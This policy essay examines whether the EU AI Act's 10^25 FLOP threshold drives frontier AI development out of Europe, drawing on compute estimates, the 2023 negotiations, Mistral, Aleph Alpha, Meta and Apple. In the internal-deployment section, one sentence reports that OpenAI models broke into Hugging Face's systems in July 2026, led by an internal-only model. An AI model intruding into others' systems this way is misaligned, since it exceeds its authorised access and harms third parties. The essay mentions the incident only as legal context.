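# Does the EU AI Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold drive frontier AI development out of Europe?

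## What the threshold requires and whom it binds

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties have taken effect in stages since then. Much of the Act concerns particular uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which are large models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT. To identify the most powerful of these, the Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). The maker of such a model has extra safety duties. A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication.

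Some companies, governments and economists have warned that rules like this push advanced AI development out of Europe. The usual answer is that the duties apply when a company sells a model in the EU, wherever it trained the model, so a company that moves away but keeps its European customers gains nothing. That answer is mostly right about the law, but it has gaps and addresses only one of the things people mean by AI being driven out.

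### How the threshold works

The total number of operations that go into training a model is its training compute. For language models there is a simple way to estimate it. A model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the hardware performs roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. So:

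training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula puts its training compute at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power used to train AI models, reaches the same figure. The legal count can be somewhat higher than the formula's result because Recital 111 of the Act includes compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data.

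The European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, also uses compute to decide which models count as general-purpose. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a lower, indicative threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models that can generate language, or images or video from text. Compute combines model size and the amount of data into one number that companies can estimate fairly easily. The Commission concedes that it is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, and allows exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP.

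The legal test in Article 51 is whether a model has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have them if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a figure negotiators settled in December 2023. Under Article 52, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Since companies plan large training runs in advance, they will often have to give notice before training ends.

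When it notifies the Commission, the company may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when it informs the company, according to the Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines. If it rejects the argument, the duties apply from the day the model crossed the threshold, so filing a weak case does not delay them.

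A model below the threshold can still be covered, because the Commission can designate it if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model above the threshold. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, and its criteria include the number of business users. A designated company can ask for reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Under Article 51, the Commission must also change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It does so by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

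### The duties and their enforcement

Every provider of a general-purpose model, however small the model, has the following duties, most of them in Article 53:

- Keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and hand it to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, on request.
- Give companies that build the model into their own products enough information to understand its capabilities and limits.
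- Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for rights holders who have opted out of text and data mining.
- Publish a summary of the training content.
- Appoint a representative in the EU, if the provider's own seat is elsewhere.

Providers that release a model under a genuinely free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties and do not need to appoint a representative. These exemptions do not cover models with systemic risk, so a company that publishes the weights of a model above the threshold must meet all the obligations.

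Article 55 adds four duties for providers of systemic-risk models. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level from the model's development, release or use. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. It must also protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on against theft and attack. Providers can demonstrate compliance through the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, or by persuading the Commission that another method is adequate.

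Most European AI companies build on models trained by others, so these duties hardly apply to them. A company that fine-tunes an existing model becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would mean about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP of additional training, which alone exceeds the systemic-risk threshold.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025. For the first year the Commission offered to work with companies informally and promised to treat those that had adopted the Code as acting in good faith, even if they had not yet implemented all of it. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

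The AI Office can demand documents and commission independent evaluations of a model (The EU AI Act Newsletter). Fines reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine a company just for refusing an information request (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company that depends on European customers, restricted access is probably a greater threat than a fine. The Office made its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after enforcement began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

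### Where a company trains and where it sells

Under Article 2, the Act binds any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Placing on the market means first making a model available in the EU in the course of business. The Commission reads this broadly to include programming interfaces, downloads, cloud services and apps that contain the model. Payment is not necessary. In the table below, "sold" is shorthand for all these forms of access.

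| A model above 10^25 FLOP | Sold in the EU | Not sold in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in the EU | All general duties and all four systemic-risk duties | No duties as a seller; in-house use is in dispute |
| Trained outside the EU | The same duties | No duties as a seller; in-house use is harder to reach |

The left-hand column sets out the market-access argument. A company that moves its training from Paris to Texas but keeps selling in Europe has the same duties on evaluations, incident reporting and cybersecurity. If it also moves its headquarters out of the EU, it must appoint an EU representative. Under Recital 106, a provider selling in Europe needs a copyright policy regardless of where it copied the training data. A company can move to the right-hand column and shed these duties only by giving up its European customers.

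This argument covers the threshold and the duties that come with it. Electricity prices, access to capital, and ordinary copyright and data protection law may also affect where a company puts its data centres, and some of these factors depend on location. That would be true without the 10^25 rule.

"Driven out" can mean three different things, and the table treats them very differently:

- Relocation is the movement of training, staff or headquarters out of the EU. The threshold gives almost no reason for it, since the duties follow the company back in with its product.
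- Withdrawal is a decision not to offer a model in the EU, wherever the company developed it. The threshold does give a reason for this, whenever a company expects to earn less from Europe than compliance will cost. But a Californian company that skips Europe has not moved any development out of Europe. What Europe loses is access.
- Some projects may never start in Europe. A founder might set up elsewhere, an investor might decline to fund a large training run, or an existing company might stop at 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Nothing visibly leaves, so this is much the hardest of the three to measure, and the table says little about it.

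People often conflate these in public debate. A withheld product does not show that developers are leaving, and the fact that none has moved does not show that the rules do no harm.

### Weak points in the market-access argument

The table covers only the moment of sale, but the Act also exempts much of the development that comes before it. Article 2(6) exempts models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Recital 25 extends this to product-oriented research. These exemptions apply wherever the laboratory is, so they give developers no reason to leave Europe.

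They are also incomplete for a company that intends to sell, because the duty to notify can arise during training and Article 55 covers risks that stem from development. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that the Code of Practice expects companies to assess risk throughout a model's life, including before release. In practice, a company cannot wait until launch to begin its safety work, but the same is true of a company in San Francisco that plans to launch in Europe.

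It is less clear whether the Act covers models that a company uses only in-house. Developers often use a model internally well before releasing it (OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months), and they may never release some models because they are more useful for writing code or helping to build the next model. Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls coverage of such use an open question. He leans towards coverage, with an exception for systems that serve only scientific research. The question gained practical importance in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI found that an internal-only research model had played the largest confirmed role. Andrš (2026) discussed the incident in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* and warned companies not to assume that the Act exempts models they keep in-house.

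The Act does not make clear whether it covers a model that its developer uses only internally. Article 2 covers general-purpose models that a provider places on the market, and a model used this way does not obviously meet that condition. However, the Commission counts a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service it provides to others, or that affect people's rights in the Union. Recital 97 exempts purely internal processes that do neither, but also states that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Recitals guide interpretation but do not bind on their own, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

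Location could matter when a company uses an AI system only in-house. Pistillo's case rests partly on the rule for AI systems (the finished applications that companies build from models), which covers a provider that supplies a system "for own use in the Union". That wording more easily covers a company using an unreleased system in Paris than one using it in California. A developer that wanted to run powerful models in-house with as little European oversight as possible would therefore have some legal reason to do it outside the Union. The advantage is probably small. It does not extend to a model that the company later sells in Europe, and California's Senate Bill 53 expressly requires large frontier developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use, which the EU Act does not spell out.

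The strongest objection is that fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on smaller companies. Evaluating a model and securing its weights costs about the same whether the company earns €200 million or €20 billion a year from it. If compliance cost €10 million a year, to take an illustrative figure, that would be 5% of the smaller company's revenue and 0.05% of the larger one's. The maximum fine also weighs more heavily on smaller companies. It is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so below €500 million in turnover, the smaller the company, the larger the share of its revenue the maximum fine represents.

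A small American company selling in the EU faces the same costs as a small French one, so the burden on small companies does not by itself put European ones at a disadvantage. But the American company can launch at home, grow, and enter Europe once it can afford to. The Act also allows a French company to sell only in the United States, but its first customers, public contracts and political support are likely to be in France, so staying out of the EU would mean abandoning its home market. Relocating would not lower the French company's costs if it still sold in France. Its dependence on the home market does make it plausible that some projects never start in Europe, or start smaller.

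The argument that compliance costs drive development out of Europe depends on how large those costs are relative to the cost of the model. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) puts the cost of a training run at the threshold at tens of millions of euros. A company that can raise that much can usually pay for a compliance team, though it might still resent the expense. A compliance cost of several million euros would be a real consideration for a company with one model near the threshold, but much less so for one training far above it.

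### How many models cross the line, and whether to move it

The fixed-cost objection gets stronger as frontier models use more compute and the threshold stays the same. Around mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models above 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it thought were below the threshold but could not rule out. Most came from American companies, with a handful from China. The French company Mistral made the two from the EU, Mistral Large and Mistral Large 2.

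These counts are rough. Many developers publish no training details, so Epoch AI inferred some of the figures from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate for Mistral Large, based on the reported cost of training, is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so close to the threshold that the true figure could easily be below it. The total must be well above 33 by now, because the leading developers have released several new generations of models since that count.

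Forecasters expect the number of models above the threshold to keep growing. A 2025 study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a low scenario of 10 and a high scenario of 80, and more than 200 by 2030. The compute behind the largest training runs was growing about 4.6-fold a year, which amounts to a tenfold increase every eighteen months. Raising the threshold once, to 10^26, would therefore restore its original selectivity only temporarily. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to either handle far more models or change the threshold over time.

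The choice of threshold matters more for Europe than the raw counts suggest. Among the models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list with a numerical estimate, only xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 were above 10^26. Raising the threshold tenfold would have exempted both Mistral models but kept the duties on some of their largest American competitors. Bertuzzi (2025), then covering EU technology policy for the news service MLex, reported in July 2025 that France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, a prominent voice on AI risk, also supported a revision, and the Commission planned to brief member states that September.

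Bertuzzi (April 2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold within months and that the Commission had still not committed to updating it. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of 2026 amendments to the Act, left the threshold unchanged, and the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has 10^25. There is no sign of a delegated act since.

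In the meantime, a company whose model is just over the threshold can use the rebuttal procedure. The legal test is whether the model matches the most advanced ones. In late 2026, a company that had trained a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about what Epoch AI estimates for the original GPT-4, would have a decent argument that the model does not. How much the procedure helps depends on how readily the Commission accepts that argument, and the company has to meet the full duties while it waits for a decision.

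## The 2023 fight over foundation models and what Mistral did next

The 10^25 threshold came out of an argument over whether the Act should regulate general-purpose models, then usually called foundation models. In late 2023, the governments of France, Germany and Italy tried to keep binding rules on these models out of the law, largely to protect two start-ups, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. An adviser to Mistral had warned that the Act could kill the company. The three governments lost most of the argument, so we can compare the warning with what the two companies did under the rules they had opposed.

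### How the talks broke down

The Commission's first draft, from April 2021, regulated AI by its use. In May 2022, France proposed regulating foundation models whatever their use, according to TIME's *E.U.’s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members*. In June 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the European Parliament adopted a text that covered all foundation models regardless of their expected impact. Member state governments, negotiating in the Council, thought this was too broad. The Commission suggested a two-tier compromise, with light duties for most models and stricter ones for the most capable.

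The talks collapsed at a technical meeting on 9 or 10 November (accounts differ), when the three governments objected to any regulation of foundation models. The Parliament's representatives left two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss, according to *AI Act at risk* (2023) by the law firm Taylor Wessing. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, said the following week that as he left the room he would have put the law's chance of passing at 10% at most. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported his remark in *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*.

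On the weekend of 18 November, Italy, France and Germany circulated their alternative, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), which proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would have to publish a document called a model card for each model, covering things like the number of parameters, the intended use, known limits, and the results of bias studies and adversarial testing. A governance body could check the cards. There would be no sanctions at first, and the EU would consider them only if developers repeatedly broke the codes and failed to correct the problem. The governments argued that the risk lies in how people apply AI and not in the technology, and they explicitly opposed having two tiers.

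One parliamentary official anonymously told Euractiv (2023) that this was "a declaration of war". Voss also rejected the proposal, arguing that even minimal self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, which the Parliament was already asking for (Meyer, 2023, *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*). Amnesty International objected publicly, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus voiced concern.

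But with the EU's three largest economies opposed, there was no qualified majority in sight in the Council for binding rules on foundation models, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). On 19 November, the Commission moved towards the three countries' position with a draft in which the most powerful models would face only a non-binding code on top of the basic duties. Negotiators met again on 27 November and made no progress. The final round was due on 6 December.

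### What the companies wanted, and whom it would have helped

Mistral was only a few months old, but it had unusually good access to the French government. Cédric O, who had been Emmanuel Macron's minister for the digital economy until 2022, advised the company and owned part of it. In June 2023 he helped organise an open letter in which more than 150 executives warned that the Parliament's text would make Europe fall behind the United States. From September, he and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, sat on a committee that advised the French government on generative AI. In October, O said the Act could "kill" Mistral. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told him publicly that former officeholders should stay out of politics related to their old portfolio.

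Aleph Alpha had a similar ally in Robert Habeck, Germany's economy minister, who appeared at the press conference for its $500 million funding round. Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, said on a panel with Habeck in October, "Personally, I believe we don't need to regulate foundational technology at all." Habeck argued that very large companies could comply with heavy rules, while a company like Aleph Alpha might struggle.

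Critics said that all this served the interests of American companies. Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) blamed the largest technology firms in its title, and those firms had lobbied throughout to weaken the law. The three-country plan would have helped them whether or not the three governments intended it to, because under it, as Meyer pointed out, the Act would have covered the ChatGPT app but not GPT-4, the model behind it.

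Mensch thought regulating the models would help the Americans. He wrote in an email to TIME that regulating applications instead was "the only way to prevent US regulatory capture" in Europe. He was presumably worried about fixed costs. That is a fair objection to the Parliament's text, which also covered small models, but a poor one to a two-tier law, because in 2023 the upper tier would have contained only American models.

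On 26 February 2024, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million and began offering Mistral's models through its Azure cloud service. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the Parliament who had worked on the Act, revived the charge that the talk of European champions had been a front for American lobbying. The deal is weak evidence of that, because the sum was small and Microsoft had reason to want lighter rules with or without a stake in Mistral. But it does show that the label "European champion" fit Mistral less well than ministers had implied.

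### The compromise of December 2023

Negotiators reached a deal late on 8 December, after three days of talks. They kept the two tiers and made the duties in both binding, with fines. The three governments had wanted codes to replace the law, but the Code of Practice became one way to show compliance with it. They did get partial exemptions for open-source models. Macron criticised the result a few days later, warning that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented. France nevertheless joined the other member states in approving the text on 2 February 2024.

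The 10^25 FLOP threshold separated the tiers and was high enough that it did not yet affect European companies. When the Commission explained the deal, it expected the threshold to cover GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Epoch AI later estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 5.0 × 10^25 for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which fits that expectation. Inflection-2, from an American start-up, was almost exactly at the threshold, having used 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP by its developer's account.

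Mistral was far below the threshold. Its newest model that month, Mixtral 8x7B, used about 13 billion parameters for each token. By the formula for training compute, a model of that size would have needed roughly 130 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, many times what anyone was using. Habeck's argument about size therefore applied much less to the final law than to the Parliament's version. A small company would have only the light duties, and would face the strict ones only once it could pay for a training run on the scale of GPT-4.

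Mistral got there within three months.

### What Mistral trained afterwards

Mistral Large came out on the day of the Microsoft announcement. Epoch AI estimates that it took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, just over the threshold. Mistral Large 2 followed in July 2024, at an estimated 2.1 × 10^25. If these rough figures are right, Mistral crossed the threshold and then nearly doubled its training compute. The strict duties for models above the threshold were not yet in force, but Mistral knew they were coming.

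These two models are evidence that Mistral kept scaling up, but the estimates do not show whether it trained them in Europe. Epoch AI assumed the prices of Scaleway, a French cloud provider, when it estimated the cost of Mistral Large, but this does not mean the machines were in France.

Mistral Large 4 is better evidence on location. Mistral introduced it on 6 October 2026, two months after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, and says it trained the model from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs in its own data centres in Europe. The model has 1 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token, an increasingly common design that makes very large models cheaper to train and run.

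Is it above the threshold? Mistral has apparently not published its training compute, so the best available answer is an estimate. Training took roughly two months, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, who gives the number of GPUs as 4,000. Taking Mistral's own 3,800, and assuming a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second for each chip:

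training compute ≈ 3,800 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 60 days × 86,400 seconds × utilisation

The result here depends heavily on utilisation, the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. The last column of the table shows how much training data each figure would imply, using the other formula, 6 × parameters × tokens, with 49 billion active parameters.

| Assumed utilisation | Estimated training compute | Implied training data |
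|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 17 trillion tokens |
| 20% | 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 34 trillion tokens |
| 35% | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 59 trillion tokens |

The two methods suggest different amounts of training compute. A hardware utilization of 35% is a reasonable guess, since Meta reported around 40% for Llama 3.1 405B and models that use only some of their parameters at a time tend to have lower utilization. But 59 trillion tokens would be a very large dataset. Alibaba reported 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models in 2025, and with that amount Mistral Large 4 would have used about 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold.

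Neither calculation fully accounts for the three more weeks Mistral spent on reinforcement learning after the preview, before it released the weights later in October. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by attempting tasks and getting feedback. If Mistral used the whole cluster at even 10% utilisation, this would add about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to lift the middle row of the table above the threshold. The model is probably slightly above the threshold, but a published figure could easily overturn this conclusion.

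Whether the model is above or below the threshold hardly matters for the question of relocation, because a European company trained it in Europe, at about that scale, after the duties had taken effect, and then published the weights. If the model is above the threshold, Mistral also gave up any claim to the open-source exemptions. It may not have had one anyway, since it planned to release the weights under its own custom licence.

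If the model is below the threshold, Mistral may have held back to avoid the strict tier. An outside observer couldn't distinguish this case from that of a company that stopped at 9 × 10^24 FLOP for legal reasons. There is no direct evidence that Mistral did this, and its stated plans are evidence against it. Guillaume Lample, its chief scientist, suggested to Franzen that Large 4 was a first version and that larger models would follow. He also said the company was expanding its training capacity, which would make little sense if it planned to stay under 10^25.

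The Act's duties do not seem to have deterred investors either. A funding round led by the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML valued Mistral at $14 billion in September 2025, according to *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers* (Goldman, 2026). A year later, five weeks after enforcement began, Mistral raised another €3 billion in a round led by Samsung. Mistral called it the largest ever for a European technology firm, according to Euronews' *Mistral AI lève un montant record de 3 milliards d'euros* (2026). It might have raised more under lighter rules, but the duties did not stop investors from funding it.

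### What Mistral now says is holding it back

In its 2026 policy paper, *European AI: A playbook to own it*, Mistral calls for, among other changes, faster visas for researchers, stock options that work across borders, and public contracts that favour European suppliers. It notes that Europe accounts for 5% of global venture capital funds, compared with 52% for the United States. It also says that expanding from Berlin to Paris can feel harder than entering the whole American market, and that European start-ups too often move abroad in search of bigger markets and simpler regulation.

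The paper covers regulation but barely mentions the 10^25 threshold. It has 22 numbered measures, and the threshold comes up only in part of one sub-point of the sixth, where Mistral asks the EU to "define systemic-risk thresholds". Mistral does not ask the EU to abolish the strict tier. Its main complaint about digital regulation is that the AI Act, the data protection rules and several cybersecurity laws overlap, each requiring its own paperwork and incident reports. It even proposes adding to the AI Act's documentation duties a life-cycle environmental assessment for AI providers with more than €500 million in annual revenue.

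Copyright gets much more space. Mistral argues that Europe's restrictive framework "significantly harms" its ability to develop frontier models. It wants protection from liability for training on material that is openly available on the web. In exchange, every commercial provider selling models in Europe, including those based abroad, would pay a levy on its revenue. Unlike the threshold, copyright rules can depend on where a company trains its models.

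Mistral also proposes a compute threshold of its own. Above some level, companies that train models in the EU would have to use certified European infrastructure, particularly for the public sector and critical uses. Unlike the AI Act's threshold, this one would depend on where training takes place, so a company could avoid it by training elsewhere. Mistral would benefit from the rule because it sells computing capacity from European data centres.

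Mistral wrote the paper to lobby, so it isn't a neutral assessment. The Act was already law by 2026, and Mistral may have seen little point in fighting the upper tier again. Still, if the company had thought the threshold was a serious obstacle to its next model, it would have had strong reason to make it more than a sub-point.

### Aleph Alpha's retreat from large models

At first sight, Aleph Alpha fits the warning better. It was supposed to be a German rival to OpenAI, but it gave up developing large language models to concentrate on specialised AI for businesses and public authorities. Andrulis has since left.

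But the threshold is an unlikely cause. Aleph Alpha changed course in 2024, before any duties for general-purpose models applied, and Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP includes none of its models. Andrulis told Bloomberg at the time that having a European language model was not enough of a business to justify the investment, though his comments about regulation a year earlier would have made it easy to blame EU rules.

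Aleph Alpha still trains models in Europe, but much smaller ones. In October 2026 it released Kolibri, an open-weight model for German and English, which it trained in Germany and Finland (Kumar, *Aleph Alpha Kolibri*, 2026). The model uses 3.46 billion parameters per token, and Aleph Alpha pre-trained it on 20 trillion tokens (Le Fil IA, *Aleph Alpha lance Kolibri, un modèle MoE anglais-allemand en poids ouverts*, 2026). That took about 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is enough for the Act to treat Kolibri as a general-purpose model but only one twenty-fourth of the threshold for the strict duties.

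In April 2026 Aleph Alpha also announced a plan to combine with Cohere, a larger Canadian developer, subject to approval by shareholders and regulators. Aleph Alpha's shareholders would receive only about a tenth of the combined company, according to a news report reposted by Infinity Compliance. This is the closest either company has come to leaving Europe, but it falls well short of that. In Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026), the companies describe the new group as anchored in both Germany and Canada, and the German retail group Schwarz is putting €500 million into it. The stated reason for combining is scale, and a group that wants to sell to European governments will have the same duties under the Act wherever its head office is.

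### How much one company can prove

Mistral's survival disproves the strongest version of the warning, that a European company could not build large models under these rules. But O made his prediction in October 2023 about a draft, and the law that passed was much easier on small developers than the Parliament's June text. The lobbying may have saved Mistral from something worse, which is hard to rule out because nobody ever had to comply with that text.

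Mistral's record also doesn't show how large its models would have been without the Act, or whether the rules led other founders to set up in California or not to start a company at all.

Mistral is also an unrepresentative example, because being European is a large part of what it sells. Governments and companies that want an alternative to American suppliers are among its main customers, and it advertises that it trained Large 4 on European machines and can serve the model under European law. If it moved to Texas, it would lose much of that appeal. A start-up selling a coding assistant to customers who don't care where it comes from has far less reason to stay in Paris.

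## Products that Meta and Apple withheld from the EU

In the summer of 2024, Meta and Apple said they would keep new AI products out of the EU, and both blamed European rules. Apple blamed a competition law, and Meta was in a dispute over personal data, but some news outlets took the companies to mean the AI Act, which was about to enter into force.

| Product | Held back | Law at issue | Arrival in the EU |
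|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Intelligence | June 2024 | Digital Markets Act | Macs in October 2024, iPhones and iPads in March 2025 |
| iPhone Mirroring | June 2024 | Digital Markets Act | Still delayed in September 2025 |
| Meta AI assistant | June 2024 | Data protection law | March 2025, text only at first |
| Multimodal Llama models | July 2024 | Data protection law | Llama 3.2 and 4 terms still exclude EU-based developers; a newer multimodal model arrived in April 2026 |

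### Meta's multimodal models

Llama is Meta's older family of open-weight models. In July 2024 Meta said it would soon release a multimodal version, able to process images as well as text, but would withhold it from the EU because of the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that Meta's problem was with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), not the AI Act, and concerned how to comply while training on Europeans' data.

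Meta had announced in May that it would train models on public Facebook and Instagram posts. It says it briefed regulators months ahead and sent EU users more than 2 billion notifications about opting out. In June it had to pause the plan, and privacy regulators then sent it dozens of questions. Meta still intended to launch the multimodal model in the United Kingdom, which has a nearly identical data protection law, so its complaint was more about how EU regulators applied the law than about the law's content.

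If the 10^25 threshold had been the reason, Meta should have withheld its largest models and offered the smaller ones. To allow this to be checked, the table gives each model's training compute, calculated with the earlier formula, using active parameters for Llama 4 and adding image training for the two Llama 3.2 models. Meta's *llama-3.2-90b-vision-instruct* model card lists about 1.78 million Nvidia H100 hours for the larger model's image training, or roughly 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation.

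| Model | Input | Estimated training compute | Open to EU-based developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Text | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes |
| Llama 3.2 90B Vision | Text and images | 9 × 10^24 FLOP | No |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | Text and images | 1 × 10^24 FLOP | No |
| Llama 4 Scout | Text and images | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Text and images | 2 × 10^24 FLOP | No |

Meta offered Europeans the one model that was clearly above the threshold and withheld a model at about a tenth of it, which is the reverse of what we would expect if the threshold drove its decisions. The withheld models all process images.

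Two of these estimates could be too low. The 90B model is close enough to the threshold that a different assumption about utilisation could put it over. Meta trained Maverick and the other Llama 4 models partly to imitate Behemoth, a much larger model with 288 billion active parameters. Running Behemoth once over all of Maverick's training data would take about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and if the Commission counted that as generating synthetic data, Maverick would be above the threshold. Neither problem affects the 11B model.

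The AI Act placed little burden on Meta for offering Llama 3.1 405B in the EU in 2024, because the systemic-risk duties did not apply until a year later. The model's availability there is therefore weaker evidence than the withholding of the small models.

Several outlets nevertheless blamed the Act. Techzine's *Why Meta will keep its multimodal AI models out of Europe* did so while citing Axios, which had reported the opposite. When Meta excluded the EU again with Llama 4 in April 2025, IO+ guessed at the motive in *European Union excluded from Llama 4 multimodal models*, writing that it "seems" to be the AI Act.

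The exclusion would also have been a poor way to escape the AI Act's threshold. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds the rights to its multimodal models from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. The restriction does not apply to people who use a product that contains such a model, and an American company may sell that product in Europe. Under the Commission's later guidelines, an upstream developer avoids a provider's duties only if it has clearly excluded the EU market, including for products built on its model. Meta's clause does not meet that condition.

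Data protection does not explain everything either, because Facebook posts contain plenty of text and Meta still released its text models in Europe during the same dispute. Meta may have thought that photos and videos of identifiable people carried more legal risk, or it may have wanted leverage with the regulators. Later events, however, fit the data protection explanation. In May 2025 Meta started training on EU adults' public posts, after making changes that the Irish regulator had sought and after a Cologne court refused to stop it. Its next major model, Muse Spark, accepts images and became available in the EU in April 2026.

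### Apple and the Digital Markets Act

Apple's case has even less to do with training compute. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Features Not Coming to European Union at Launch* (2024) reported that on 21 June 2024 Apple said it would withhold Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features for tasks such as summarising emails, from the EU. Apple also held back iPhone Mirroring, which lets people control their phone from a Mac, and improvements to screen sharing, neither of which was an AI product in any important sense.

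Apple cited the Digital Markets Act, which imposes competition rules on "gatekeepers", very large platforms that the Commission designates mainly by revenue, market value and number of users. Gatekeepers must make some functions of their platforms work with rival products. Apple said this could force it to compromise privacy and security. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, replied that withholding the features was "another way of disabling competition where they have a stronghold already", according to the law firm Macfarlanes' *Digital Markets Act casts uncertainty over EU launch of Apple Intelligence*.

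*Some European users will get access to Apple Intelligence after all* (Meyer, 2024) reported that Apple said in August 2024 it would offer Apple Intelligence to Mac users in the EU. The Commission had designated the iPhone and iPad operating systems under the Digital Markets Act, but not the Mac's. Apple therefore withheld AI features from the devices that law covered while offering largely the same features on the Mac. The AI Act and the GDPR apply to Macs as much as to iPhones, so neither can explain the difference.

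The delay on iPhones and iPads lasted about five months from the American launch. iPhone Mirroring took much longer, and in September 2025 Apple still listed it among the features it had delayed because of the Digital Markets Act.

### Meta's refusal to sign the Code of Practice

Meta's objections in July 2025 did concern the AI Act. Eight days after the Code of Practice came out, Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the company would not sign it. He argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. He also said it would "throttle the development and deployment" of the most advanced models in Europe and hold back European firms that wanted to build on them (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*).

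Most of Meta's main American competitors did sign the code. Kroet (2025) reported 26 companies among the first signatories. The European Commission's list in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Mistral and Aleph Alpha. OpenAI signed even though its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in 2023 that the company would cease operating in the EU if it could not comply with the planned Act, according to DW.

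Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Code's chapter on safety and security, which covers models with systemic risk and therefore depends on the threshold. It rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright, which also apply to smaller models, and called the copyright provisions an overreach. This suggests that xAI did not see the threshold as the main problem.

Meta has the same duties without signing the Code of Practice, but it loses some predictability. When overseeing signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, also expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines.

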